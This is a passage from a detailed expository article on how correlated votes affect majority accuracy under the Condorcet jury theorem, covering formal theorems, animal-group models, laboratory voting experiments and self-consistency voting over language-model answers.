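Accuracy can fall as the group grows even when easy problems outnumber difficult ones overall. A surplus of easy problems at one distance x from one half cannot reliably make up for a shortage at another, because the powers of ¼ − x² shrink at different speeds, most slowly when x is small. In a large group, whether accuracy rises or falls therefore depends on the smallest x at which easy and difficult problems are not equally common. If difficult problems are more common there, accuracy eventually falls, however many very easy problems there are. If difficult problems are more common only at larger distances, and the excess is small enough, accuracy may still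 rise at every step. The premise is thus sufficient for accuracy to rise, but not necessary.

In the opinion-leader model with p = 0.6 and π = 0.3, the smaller distance comes to dominate as the group grows. Competence is above one half, and favourable cases outnumber unfavourable ones by three to two. But accuracy in favourable cases is 0.72, which is 0.22 above one half, while accuracy in unfavourable cases is 0.42, only 0.08 below it. The brackets are therefore +0.6 at x = 0.22 and −0.4 at x = 0.08. When the group grows from one voter to three, the gain from favourable cases is about 3.4 times the loss from unfavourable ones. This ratio falls by about 17 per cent with every further pair of voters, so accuracy peaks at 15 voters.

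If influence is above the threshold and below 1, this problem arises for every p above one half. Voters' accuracy is closer to one half when the leader is wrong than when the leader is right, so the premise fails. If influence is at or below the threshold, voters' accuracy is at least one half in both cases, and the premise holds.

*Independent opinions?* contains a simpler theorem for when voters' accuracies on easy and difficult problems are equally far from one half, such as 0.7 and 0.3 in the jury example. Larger groups are then more accurate if easy problems are more common and less accurate if difficult problems are more common. If the two are equally common, group size makes no difference. According to the paper, this result does not extend to unequal distances, so larger groups may do worse even if most problems are easy.

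### Deliberation and education

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that their theorem restores the importance of education and deliberation. In the classical theorem, education hardly matters for a large electorate, because a competence of 0.51 is already enough for near certainty, and deliberation even looks dangerous, because it can make votes dependent. In their theorem, education can raise the ceiling on accuracy by turning difficult problems into easy ones. A discussion before the vote is a common cause and therefore part of the problem, so it does not violate independence given the problem. Jeremy Waldron's claim that persuasion leaves votes independent is thus correct for a fixed problem, but not for a range of problems on which discussions sometimes go wrong.

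For a very large group, however, education raises the ceiling only if it lifts case accuracy on some problems from below one half to at least one half. In the six-value example, suppose training raises θ to 0.6 on the problems where it was 0.4. Competence rises only from 0.57 to 0.61, but the ceiling rises from 0.65 to 0.85. If training instead raises θ to 0.8 on the problems where it was 0.6, competence rises to 0.64 but the ceiling remains 0.65.

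This second kind of training also violates the premise, because no problems with θ = 0.6 are left to match those with θ = 0.4. The accuracy of eleven voters rises from 0.612 to 0.694, but that of a very large group is only 0.65. The training helps every finite group of more than one voter, but adding voters no longer always improves accuracy.

According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, deliberation is beneficial if it shifts the distribution of case accuracy upwards. Much of the old worry about independence remains in this condition. Suppose voters have a case accuracy of 0.6 on every problem without discussion. After a discussion, it is 0.9 on three quarters of problems but 0.1 on the rest, where someone persuades almost everyone of a falsehood. Competence rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and the accuracy of a three-voter majority rises from 0.648 to 0.736. But the accuracy that large groups approach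 falls from 1 to 0.75. Counting the discussion as part of the problem does not remove this loss, which then appears as greater variation in θ.

### Which common causes count

The theorem depends on fixing all the common causes of the votes, and Dietrich says that identifying them is a subtle question. If the description of the problem leaves out a common cause, such as room temperature, the votes remain correlated. He excludes private causes, such as whether one juror slept well, because a description that includes too much leaves nothing about the votes to chance.

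Even without private causes, votes may depend little on chance. If all jurors see the same evidence and interpret it with perfect rationality, the evidence alone may determine each vote, so that θ is always either 0 or 1. A jury of a thousand is then exactly as accurate as one juror. In the 2004 model, adding jurors helps only because they misread the evidence in different ways.

Causes shared by only some voters also create a problem for the theorem. Suppose two of the advisers had the same teacher, whose theory works well in some recessions and badly in others. Holding fixed whether the theory works removes the extra correlation between these two advisers, but gives them a different case accuracy from the others. The theorem requires all voters to have the same case accuracy; otherwise, adding voters may reduce the majority's accuracy.

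Holding all common causes fixed does not always make votes independent in the way the theorem requires. Votes remain dependent if they affect each other directly. They can also be dependent when the correct answer depends on several voters' private information, because the theorem holds the correct answer fixed too. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, two experts predict whether two parties will form a coalition, which requires both parties to be willing. Each expert studies a different party and predicts a coalition if that party seems willing. If the experts judge their parties correctly and no coalition forms, at least one party was unwilling, so at least one expert was right. Learning that the first expert was wrong then shows that the second was right. Their votes have no common cause and are independent when the correct answer is not held fixed, but holding it fixed makes their errors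 negatively correlated.

The theorem does not require a list of causes if voters are interchangeable and their number could grow without limit, because θ is then the share of correct votes in an unlimited group. Any list of causes that makes the votes independent and equally accurate therefore gives the same distribution of θ. Estimating this distribution would require votes on many problems whose answers later became known, preferably from large groups, since the share of correct votes in a committee of five varies a good deal by chance even when θ does not.

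The estimate would also apply only to problems of the kind sampled. Dietrich notes that the same person may be competent on one class of problems but not another. A jury's ceiling might be high for criminal trials in general but much lower for trials in which the defendant falsely confessed.

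## What a correlation coefficient leaves open (2008 to 2017)

Groups with the same competence and correlation can differ greatly in accuracy, which is why Ladha's limit has to be so strict. Work from 2008 onwards measured this range and looked for other facts about a group that would narrow it.

### Four groups with the same correlation

Suppose that a very large group of interchangeable voters has competence 0.6 and that any two votes have a correlation of 0.09. The case accuracy θ then has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09 × 0.24 = 0.0216. Many distributions have this mean and variance. If θ has only two possible values, their distances from 0.6 must multiply to 0.0216. The values could be 0.51 in 73 per cent of cases and 0.84 in the other 27 per cent, since their distances from 0.6 are 0.09 and 0.24. They could also be 0.49 in 64 per cent of cases and about 0.80 in the other 36 per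 cent.

The table compares these two groups with two from earlier sections, one in which voters copy an equally competent leader with influence 0.3 and one in which θ follows a beta distribution, as in a Pólya urn.

| Case accuracy θ | 11 voters | 101 voters | 10,001 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 or 0.84 | 0.655 | 0.694 | 0.983 | 1 |
| Beta distribution | 0.689 | 0.738 | 0.747 | 0.747 |
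| 0.42 or 0.72 (leader) | 0.682 | 0.621 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.49 or 0.80 | 0.658 | 0.628 | 0.374 | 0.359 |

In a very large group, the majority is right whenever θ is above one half. In the first group θ is always above one half, but in the last group it is only when θ is 0.80, so the majority is right 36 per cent of the time even though each member is right 60 per cent of the time. The mean and variance of θ do not determine how often it falls below one half. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the probability that θ is at least one half is at least 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.0216), or 0.316. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.09, the accuracy of a very large group can therefore lie anywhere from just above 0.316 to 1.

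The four groups differ little in accuracy when they are small. With three voters, all four are between 0.629 and 0.638. With eleven, the group that becomes infallible as it grows is the least accurate, because voters with a case accuracy of 0.51 need thousands of colleagues before their slight advantage over a coin toss matters. A small committee's record may therefore be little help in predicting how a large electorate with the same competence and correlation would perform.

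### When the effective number of votes is a safe guide

A correlation of 0.09 keeps the effective number of votes below 1/0.09, or about 11. Eleven independent voters with competence 0.6 have a group accuracy of 0.753, and the limit for the beta distribution is 0.747. The two figures are close because the share of correct votes has the same mean, nearly the same standard deviation and roughly the same bell shape in both cases, so it falls below one half about equally often. In the other three groups, the share has the same mean and standard deviation but clusters around two values, and the effective-number shortcut can be wrong by 39 percentage points.

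The shortcut is therefore reasonable when many separate influences each affect only a few voters. In the earlier example of a million voters in households of four, the vote share is the average of 250,000 independent household votes, so its distribution is close to normal. The shortcut is risky when one witness, newspaper or leader influences a large part of the group.

If the effective number is very large, majority rule is reliable whatever the cause of the correlation. For p = 0.6, Ladha's theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.99 if the effective number is at least 2,376, but an effective number that large requires an average correlation below about 0.0004.

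### Kaniovski's bounds and two theorems

The same problem arises in a jury of three, where the algebra is simple. Adding up the probabilities that each pair of jurors is right counts a unanimous correct vote three times, so

group accuracy = 3 · P(two particular jurors are right) − 2 · P(all three are right).

Competence and correlation determine the probability that two given jurors are both right, but not the probability that all three are. Kaniovski takes three jurors with competence p = 0.75 and correlation ρ = 0.2, so the probability that two given jurors are both right is 0.5625 + 0.2 × 0.1875 = 0.6. Group accuracy is then 1.8 minus twice the probability that all three are right. He finds the best and worst cases by linear programming, a method for maximising or minimising a sum under constraints, and compares them with three ways of filling in the missing information.

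| Distribution of votes | All three right | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.550 | 0.700 |
| No correlations beyond pairs | 0.506 | 0.788 |
| Maximum entropy (as random as possible) | 0.498 | 0.804 |
| Closest to independence | 0.478 | 0.844 |
| Best case | 0.450 | 0.900 |

In the worst case, the jury is less accurate than a single juror. Even if every pair of votes is uncorrelated, accuracy can range from 0.813 to 0.938, because three votes can be dependent even when each pair is independent. The range is much narrower if the three jurors could belong to an unlimited group of interchangeable voters. For p = 0.75 and ρ = 0.2, it is then 0.78 to 0.84.

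Larger juries leave far more open. A full description of eleven votes needs 2,036 correlation coefficients in addition to the competences, and only 55 of them concern pairs. Kaniovski's first theorem sets all the others to zero, following a representation that the statistician R. R. Bahadur published in 1961. Group accuracy is then

T(n, p) − ρ(p−½) · n(n−1) · C(n−2, (n−1)/2) · (p(1−p))^((n−1)/2),

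where T(n, p) is the accuracy of n independent voters. Positive correlation therefore makes a competent jury less accurate, and negative correlation makes it more accurate.

Kaniovski also finds that enlarging a positively correlated jury can first reduce its accuracy and then, past a certain size, increase it. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.28, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.815 for three jurors, 0.813 for five and 0.822 for seven. The opinion-leader model has the reverse pattern, with accuracy first rising and then falling as the jury grows.

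The finding does not show that a large electorate eventually overcomes a fixed correlation, because the largest correlation that Bahadur's simplified distribution allows shrinks as the electorate grows. The distribution exists only if ρ is at most 2/(n−1), and often ρ must be smaller still, since otherwise some combinations of votes would have negative probabilities. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.28, nine jurors are already too many, because ρ can then be at most 0.25.

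The second theorem uses the distribution with the smallest sum of squared differences from the probabilities under independence. Correlation then has no effect on the accuracy of a simple majority. It makes wide margins more likely and narrow ones less likely, but by the same amounts for correct and incorrect majorities. For the three jurors in the table, the probability of a unanimous correct vote rises from 0.422 under independence to 0.478. Each of the three ways for exactly two jurors to be right becomes less likely by a third of that increase, so the probability of a correct majority stays at 0.844. This result holds only under simple majority rule. If the jury had to be unanimous, correlation would make both correct and incorrect verdicts more common.

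Kaniovski restricts the second theorem to equally competent jurors, but the same symmetry applies to unequal ones as long as no probability becomes negative. In his example, jurors with competences of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.6 and a correlation of 0.2 have a group accuracy of 0.72, the same as if they voted independently.

Both theorems fill in missing correlations by a mathematical rule, without describing how voters come to depend on each other. The two rules lead to different conclusions about whether correlation matters at all. A model of what the voters share can answer that question for a particular kind of group.

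### Shared cues and small groups

Biologists have studied such a model for animals that decide together, for instance about where to migrate. In *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, Kao and Couzin (2014) consider groups that choose between two options using two cues. All the animals get the same information from one cue, and each samples the second cue independently. Kao and Couzin find that accuracy keeps rising with group size in only a minority of environments. More often, a finite and frequently small group is the most accurate.

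If each animal follows the shared cue with probability π and its private cue otherwise, the group behaves like voters with an opinion leader. Suppose the private cue is right with probability 0.7, the shared cue is right with probability 0.6, and π = 0.5. Each animal is then right with probability 0.85 when the shared cue is right and 0.35 when the cue is wrong.

| Animals | Group accuracy |
|---|---|
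| 1 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 0.678 |
| 9 | 0.665 |
| 51 | 0.605 |
| limit | 0.600 |

Accuracy is highest with five animals and then falls, for the same reason that it falls beyond 15 voters in the opinion-leader example. When the shared cue is wrong, five animals still choose correctly 24 per cent of the time, because enough of them sometimes pick the right option by chance, whereas a group of thousands almost never chooses correctly. Kao and Couzin therefore attribute the success of small groups to the randomness in their decisions.

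In this version of the model, accuracy peaks at a finite group size greater than one only if the private cue is better than a coin toss and animals follow the shared cue with a probability above the influence threshold (0.286 here) but below one. The shared cue must also be right often enough for the first two companions to improve accuracy, which in this example is more than 43 per cent of the time. With a worse shared cue, an animal would do best alone.

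A large group can still make decisions like a small one. In Princeton University's *Too many chefs* (2014), Couzin stresses that accuracy depends on how many individuals make the decision, which in a school of fish may be only a few. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* extends the model to groups divided into subgroups. Dividing a large group makes it behave like a smaller one because information is lost, much as an indirect vote ignores margins. With the numbers above, nine animals deciding by direct majority are right with probability 0.665. If three subgroups of three each take a majority vote and the majority of subgroups decides, the probability is 0.671.

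### Conditions for near certainty

Peleg and Zamir (2010; journal version 2012), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, ask when group accuracy tends to 1, whatever the dependence between votes. For interchangeable voters, they show that this happens exactly when θ is above one half with probability 1. Of the four groups with ρ = 0.09, only the first meets this condition.

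For other voters, they prove that the majority cannot be almost certain to be right if the variance of the vote share stays above (p−½)(1−p), where p is average competence. If the majority is almost always right, the share of correct votes almost always lies between one half and 1. A share with mean p in that range has the largest variance when it is always either one half or 1, and that variance is (p−½)(1−p). For p = 0.6 this is 0.04.

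If all voters have the same competence and every pair has the same correlation, dividing this maximum by p(1−p) turns it into a limit on correlation:

ρ ≤ 1 − 1/(2p).

The right side is the influence threshold π*, and Ladha's limit for a very large group is π* squared. With p = 0.6, a large majority is sure to be right more often than a single voter if ρ is below 0.028, and its accuracy cannot approach certainty if ρ is above 0.167. A correlation of 0.09 lies between the two limits, so neither result is guaranteed.

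Meeting the limit on variance does not ensure that the majority is right. Suppose that slightly more than half of the voters in a large electorate are always right, so the majority is too, while the rest vote as a bloc that is right 20 per cent of the time. Average competence is about 0.6, and the variance of the vote share is about 0.04. If the bloc gains just enough members to form the majority, the average and the variance hardly change, but the majority is now right only 20 per cent of the time.

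Peleg and Zamir also give a condition that is sufficient for any group. As the group grows, the variance of the vote share must become negligible compared with the square of the distance between average competence and one half, so that the expected share lies more and more standard deviations above one half. Competence may even decline towards one half, provided it does so slowly enough. For a million independent voters with a competence of only 0.505, the expected share is still ten standard deviations above one half.

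These conditions also matter for strategic voting. In 1998 Andrew McLennan showed that if all voters want the group to be right, any way of voting that maximises group accuracy is an equilibrium: no voter can improve the result by changing strategy alone. Suppose 40 per cent of voters have independent information that is right with probability 0.6, while everyone else has information that is always wrong. If all voters follow their information, only 24 per cent of votes are correct. If the misinformed voters toss coins instead, 54 per cent are correct, and the majority in a large group is almost always right. There must therefore be an equilibrium at least as accurate as this, although voters may not know enough about each other to find it.

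Pivato shows that Ladha's condition of vanishing average covariance also works for many voting rules besides majority rule, including plurality rule and taking the median or average of numerical estimates. These rules represent each vote as a point in space and choose the outcome from the average of the points. Each voter's expected vote must lie well inside the region that represents the correct answer, and the region must be convex so that the average of these expected votes lies inside it too. If the voters' errors have bounded variance and their average covariance vanishes, the actual average is almost certain to be close enough to the expected one to give the correct answer.

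Pivato applies this result to social networks. If only neighbours in the network have correlated errors, average covariance approaches zero as the population grows, as long as the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population. If each of a million voters has a correlation of 0.5 with 150 acquaintances and of 0 with everyone else, the average correlation is 0.000075 and the effective number of votes is about 13,000. Ladha's theorem then guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.998 for p = 0.6. Some people may have a very large number of contacts, provided that the average stays low. More distant voters may also be correlated if the correlation weakens fast enough with distance. A broadcaster that reaches everyone would violate the condition, because it links every pair of voters however large the population is.

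### Discussion in a social network

Pivato's network result starts from the correlations between voters. In July 2026 Braha and de Aguiar published a model that derives them from a long campaign. A few committed leaders never change their minds, and the other voters have no information of their own. At each step, one ordinary voter consults a randomly chosen person, who may be a leader. The voter copies that person's opinion with probability r and otherwise adopts the opposite one.

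If everyone can consult everyone else and voters always copy (r = 1), the votes eventually have the same distribution as draws from a Pólya urn. Three leaders for the correct option and two for the wrong one correspond to the earlier urn with three white balls and two black, so competence is again 0.6 and the accuracy of a very large group is 0.688. With 101 voters, the majority is right with probability 0.684, compared with 0.979 if each voter consulted only the leaders, which would make the votes independent. In this example, discussion doesn't change individual competence, but it spreads some people's errors to others.

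Braha and de Aguiar prove that for any odd number of voters above one, the majority is more accurate than a single voter whenever voters are right more than half the time after the campaign. In very large groups, this advantage lasts only if voters always copy. If they occasionally adopt the opposite opinion instead, individual and group accuracy both tend to one half. With r = 0.99 and the same five leaders, each of 10,001 voters is right with probability 0.502, and their majority is right with probability about 0.53. Rare reversals have this large effect because voters in a large population mostly consult each other and rarely meet one of the five leaders. If the number of leaders grew in proportion to the electorate, individual accuracy would stay above one half and group accuracy would tend to 1.

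The study also simulates networks in which voters consult only their neighbours and the leaders. Networks with a few highly connected people produce stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than random networks, because many others copy these people's errors. Correlations are weaker and majorities more accurate when voters are arranged in a ring and consult only those nearby. In every network tested, the majority is more accurate than a single voter but less accurate than it would be without discussion.

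Under Pivato's condition, which assumes that only neighbours' errors are correlated, the majority can still be almost certain to be right even when some people are highly connected. In the simulations, however, two voters who have never met can make the same mistake because both copied the same well-connected person, or copied someone who had. Counting direct contacts may therefore understate how many voters share a source.

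## Experiments with human voters who share a source (1996 onward)

In the models so far, the modeller chooses how much a leader or a shared cue influences voters. Laboratory experiments can measure that influence, because the experimenter knows the right answer and what each voter has heard. They can also test whether voters deliberately give an expert less weight when they know that everyone has heard the same expert, a possibility that most of the models leave out.

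### Why a rational voter may discount a public signal

In 1996 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that voters who all want the right decision may have reason not to vote for the option that each thinks best. A vote changes the result only if the other votes are tied, so a rational voter should consider what a tie would reveal.

Suppose each of 15 voters has a private signal that is right with probability 0.65, and all hear an expert who is right with probability 0.7. The expert and the private signals err independently. If a voter's signal contradicts the expert, the expert is right with probability 0.56, so a sincere voter sides with the expert. But if everyone does this, the group only repeats the expert's opinion and is right with probability 0.7. A majority vote on the private signals alone would be right with probability 0.887.

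Now suppose the other 14 voters all follow their private signals. In a tie, seven signals favour each option, so they cancel out. The last voter then has only the expert and one private signal to go on, and should follow the expert. So it is not an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the expert.

In an equilibrium between these extremes, voters whose own signal disagrees with the expert side with the expert only occasionally. A tie is then evidence against the expert, because some of the votes on the expert's side came from voters whose own signals disagreed. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, show that no other strategy shared by all voters makes the group more accurate. With the numbers above, voters should side with the expert in about 2.5 per cent of such conflicts in a group of 15, and in about 6 per cent in a group of seven. By their formula,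 15 voters should always follow the expert only if the expert is right more than 99.3 per cent of the time.

However, everyone following the expert is also an equilibrium, because no single voter can then change the result by voting differently. Theory alone does not predict which equilibrium people will reach.

### An expert whom everyone hears

Kawamura and Vlaseros ran this game at the University of Edinburgh. A computer hid a prize in a blue or a yellow box, and committees of seven or 15 people voted on which box to open. Each committee stayed together for 60 rounds. After every round its members learned where the prize was and how many votes each box had received. Some committees had an expert signal and others had only private signals.

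When the two signals conflicted, members sided with the expert 65 per cent of the time in committees of seven and 69 per cent in committees of 15. These shares correspond to the influence π in the opinion-leader model and are about three times the threshold of 0.231 for p = 0.65, above which the majority in a large group almost always follows the leader, even when the leader is wrong. All 360 decisions by the committees of 15 agreed with the expert, and members' tendency to follow the expert hardly weakened over the 60 rounds.

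Under the log-odds weights that are best for independent sources, the expert counts as much as 1.37 private signals, enough to reverse a lead of one signal but not a lead of three. A committee of 15 should therefore follow the majority of its private signals unless they split eight to seven, when it should follow the expert. The correct side leads by three or more with probability 0.755, and the signals split eight to seven with probability 0.203, so the best rule is right with probability 0.755 + 0.7 × 0.203 = 0.897.

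| | 7 members | 15 members |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Majority of private signals | 0.800 | 0.887 |
| Efficient equilibrium | 0.803 | 0.888 |
| Best rule for all signals | 0.821 | 0.897 |
| Observed, no expert | 0.700 | 0.828 |
| Observed, with expert | 0.739 | 0.700 |

For a committee of 15, an expert can add at most one percentage point to the accuracy of the private signals. In the laboratory, the expert lowered the committees' accuracy by 13 points. Members would have been right 88 per cent of the time if they had voted on the private signals they received, so bad luck with the signals does not explain the drop. The result for committees of seven is less clear. Members of those without an expert voted against their only signal 15 per cent of the time, which lowered the benchmark, and the difference between committees with and without an expert is not statistically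 significant.

Judging from the reported voting frequencies, the expert raised the accuracy of an average member of a committee of 15 from about 62 per cent to about 67 per cent. But the expert also raised the correlation between two members' votes to about 0.41, so the majority could almost never correct the expert's mistakes.

*Voting with public information* (2015) proposes avoiding the problem by making the number of votes needed to win depend on the public signal. In the Edinburgh game, the expert's option could win with seven of the 15 votes, while the other option would need nine. If members then voted according to their private signals, the result would follow the best rule, and no member would gain by voting differently.

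Several experts can also do harm if some have larger audiences than others. *Swing voters curse in social networks* (2016) models experts who advise other voters before a majority vote, and reports laboratory evidence that the structure of the network matters. If more than half of the voters always follow the same expert, that expert alone decides the result, even if every expert gives honest advice. The leader of the largest bloc had the same power in the earlier example of nine voters.

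### Why people followed the expert

Kawamura and Vlaseros ran further committees of 15 to find out whether people trusted the expert or only used the public signal to coordinate. The public signal in these committees was right 60 per cent of the time, less often than a private one. When it conflicted with their private signal, members now sided with it only 18 per cent of the time, so its accuracy mattered. Another version had no expert, but members learned at the start that the prize would be in the blue box 70 per cent of the time. This information is mathematically equivalent to the expert's signal, but it did not appear on the screen in every round. Members followed it in 40 per cent of conflicts, still well above the threshold, and 92 per cent of the committees' decisions agreed with it.

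A questionnaire at the end suggests that many people did not see how a majority vote could improve accuracy. Participants chose whether a computer should vote on everyone's behalf according to all 15 private signals or according to a public signal that was right 70 per cent of the time. Only 39 per cent chose the private signals, although these would give the right answer 88.7 per cent of the time. People seem to have compared the public signal with their own single signal, as if they were deciding alone.

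Understanding the benefit of a vote helped only in part. In the committees with an expert, people who answered this question and a similar one correctly still sided with the expert in 54 per cent of the cases where the expert and their private signal conflicted, compared with 79 per cent for the rest. Most of those who answered correctly expected the majority to get the question with the 70 per cent signal wrong, so they may have concluded that their own votes could not matter. But given how the others actually voted, a member who wanted the committee to be right should have followed the private signal, because a close vote would have meant that many private signals opposed the expert.

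In these committees the experimenters supplied the shared source, but other experiments suggest that people also seek one out. In *Information Choice in a Social Learning Experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between a private signal and a look at earlier participants' guesses. When there were at least two earlier guesses, most participants chose to see them more often than they should have. *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) reports that in some conditions people vote for their group to acquire public information more readily than their own willingness to pay for it would suggest.

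### Polls on easy and misleading questions

Unlike the voters in Edinburgh, those in *The dark side of the vote* (Morton, Piovesan and Tyran, 2019) did not know exactly how accurate their signals were. Students in Copenhagen answered 30 quiz questions with two possible answers each, and earned money whenever the majority of their group of five was right. Some could revise their answers after seeing a poll of earlier participants' answers to the same question.

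The researchers sorted the questions by how well 25 other students did when answering alone. At least 60 per cent of these students were right on each of the 15 easy questions, and at most 40 per cent on each of the eight misleading ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Individuals, no poll | Groups, no poll | Individuals, with poll | Groups, with poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
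| Easy (15) | 76 | 87 | 89 | 97 |
| Hard (7) | 50 | 53 | 45 | 41 |
| Misleading (8) | 36 | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| All (30) | 59 | 63 | 60 | 60 |

Even without a poll, voters share a source, the question, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem. Majority voting improved the answers to easy questions but worsened the answers to misleading ones. If the 25 students were typical, even a very large group of independent voters would be right on at most 22 of the 30 questions.

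The poll moved case accuracy further from one half, raising it on some questions and lowering it on others. Over all questions, individuals were about as accurate as before, but groups were no longer more accurate than their individual members. The overall fall in group accuracy from 63 to 60 per cent could easily be chance, but the changes on easy and misleading questions are too large to be.

Other participants learned what percentage of earlier participants had been right, but not which answer they had chosen. Someone who learns that most people got a question wrong should usually reverse their own answer. If everyone had done so on the misleading questions, groups would have been right about 75 per cent of the time. They were right only 29 per cent of the time, almost the same as with no information. Morton and colleagues suggest that this inference is harder than following a poll, because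 people must realise that they probably made the same mistake as everyone else. Overconfidence may also have contributed. The students who answered alone thought they had got 67 per cent of the questions right, when the true figure was 60.

### Votes cast in sequence

When people vote one after another and can see the running count, each new vote may partly repeat the earlier ones, as in the Pólya urn. The final count may then contain fewer separate judgements than a poll of people who answered independently. Frey and van de Rijt (2020) compared such sequences with independent votes on the same questions in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*.

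Their laboratory experiment had eight sessions, in each of which roughly 12 people voted in sequence. On 25 of the 30 questions, most people answered correctly on their own. For these questions, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when people voted independently and in 160 when they could see the count of votes so far. No session had more correct majorities with the count than without it. As with the expert in Edinburgh, individual votes became more accurate while majorities became less accurate.

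In online groups of 100, later voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities on difficult questions persisted. A model in the paper's appendix offers an explanation. Let d be the probability that a person answering alone is wrong, x the share of earlier votes that were correct, and s the strength of social influence. The log-odds that the next vote is correct are

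log((1−d)/d) + s(2x−1).

With s = 3 and d = 0.3, long sequences have one stable outcome, in which about 98 per cent of voters are right. With d = 0.4 there is also a stable outcome in which only 19 per cent are right, and a few early mistakes can lead a group to it. But Frey and van de Rijt's estimate of average influence corresponds to a strength below 2, at which the model has only one stable outcome. The wrong majorities online might therefore have disappeared in sequences much longer than 100.

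### When seeing other votes helps

Social influence had the opposite effect on questions that most people got wrong. In the online groups of 100, independent majorities were right on 9 per cent of these questions, and majorities that could see the count were right on 30 per cent. Online groups of 15 showed no improvement. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early correct votes may lead others to notice what they had missed. This fits the laboratory sessions, where individual accuracy on such questions rose from 41 to 57 per cent, but in the groups of 100 it stayed at about 38 per cent, and chance is a simpler explanation. A large independent group almost always reaches the tempting wrong answer, but when voters can see the count, the first several votes can happen to be correct and later voters can follow them.

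This also explains why the poll in Copenhagen had the opposite effect on misleading questions. It reported the completed votes of dozens of people, so it nearly always favoured the wrong answer. The first few votes in a sequence vary much more.

The order in which people form and share their opinions also affects accuracy. According to Frey and van de Rijt, earlier experiments found that groups became more accurate when members first voted independently and then revised their votes after seeing the others'. But independent first votes are not essential. In the mock juries of *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, sequential voting led to correct verdicts more often than simultaneous voting, mainly because simultaneous voters acquitted too many guilty defendants.

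### Conformity and correlation neglect

People may also follow others because they want to agree with them, or because they mistake repeated information for new information. The wish to agree probably had little effect in Edinburgh, where the votes were anonymous. That wish is harder to rule out in experiments that show participants other people's answers.

Incentives can change how much people conform, but findings differ on the direction. In *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), people who saw each other's answers moved towards the group average when the experimenters rewarded individual accuracy, and the group became less accurate. Rewards for collective accuracy made opinions more diverse and the group more accurate. Frey and van de Rijt found the reverse in their online groups of 15, where people paid only for their own answers responded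 about a third less to earlier votes than people whose pay also depended on the group. One difference is that Frey and van de Rijt's participants chose between two answers, so they could not move partway towards an average.

Correlation neglect means treating related pieces of information as if they were independent. Suppose ten earlier voters agree, but only two judged for themselves, each with competence 0.6, and the other eight copied them. The odds that they are right are 2.25 to 1, but someone who counts ten independent judgements will put the odds at about 58 to 1. This error could strengthen the cascades in sequential voting, although Frey and van de Rijt's comparison does not separate it from justified trust in earlier voters. It cannot explain the results in Edinburgh, because the expert's signal there was independent of the private ones.

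Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin showed in a 2015 model that correlation neglect can even improve elections. Voters in the model underestimate the correlation between their sources, so they are too confident in what they have read and more willing to vote against their party because of it. For example, a loyal voter might abandon a party only if the odds against its policy exceed 3 to 1. Two newspapers carry the same report against the policy, which is right with probability 0.65, so the true odds are 1.86 to 1 and the voter should stay loyal. If the voter treats the papers as independent, the odds appear to be 3.45 to 1, and the voter follows the report and abandons the party. This helps a large electorate if different voters read different reports, but if everyone reads the same one, the majority repeats its errors.

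### From the laboratory to elections

Kawamura and Vlaseros chose an expert only slightly more accurate than a private signal, so that following the expert would make committees less accurate than voting on their private signals. If the expert had been right 90 per cent of the time, the same deference would have made the committees more accurate than a majority of their private signals, which is right at most 88.7 per cent of the time. Their experiment measures how readily people follow an expert, but not how often real experts make electorates less accurate.

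The net effect of polls in Copenhagen likewise depends on which questions the researchers selected. The poll raised group accuracy by 10 percentage points on easy questions and lowered it by 20 on misleading ones. Leaving aside the hard questions, the poll would therefore help overall if easy questions were more than twice as common as misleading ones. Nobody knows this ratio for the questions voters face in elections, and many political questions have no agreed answer from which to calculate it.

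The participants also shared an interest in finding the right answer, could not abstain, and in Edinburgh knew the accuracy of every source. Real voters may want different things, choose their own news, and not know that two of their sources rely on the same report. In a national election, the influence threshold applies to the average voter. The strong tendency of students in a laboratory to follow experts is therefore a reason for concern about one shared source, but it is little evidence about an electorate divided among many.

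## Majority votes over repeated answers from one language model (2022 to 2026)

In the Edinburgh experiment, committee members all heard the same expert, but each also had a private signal. Repeated answers from one language model draw on no private information, because the same program produces them all. A majority vote over these answers still often improves accuracy, up to a limit that follows from the theory of correlated votes.

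### How self-consistency works

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most likely token, so the same question normally gets the same answer. Under sampling, the program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answers vary. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary.

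In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) took a vote among a language model's varying answers to the same question. They gave the model a few worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, followed by a new question, and sampled 40 separate answers, each with its own reasoning. They then ignored the reasoning and chose the most common final answer.

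In one example, a 60-mile bicycle trip has a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled answers reached the correct 25 in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other first placed the second stop at mile 45.

A vote may beat greedy decoding because the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. Suppose the most likely line of reasoning has probability 0.3 and ends in a mistake, while seven others have probability 0.1 each and end in the right answer. Greedy decoding may follow the mistaken line every time, but 70 per cent of samples are right.

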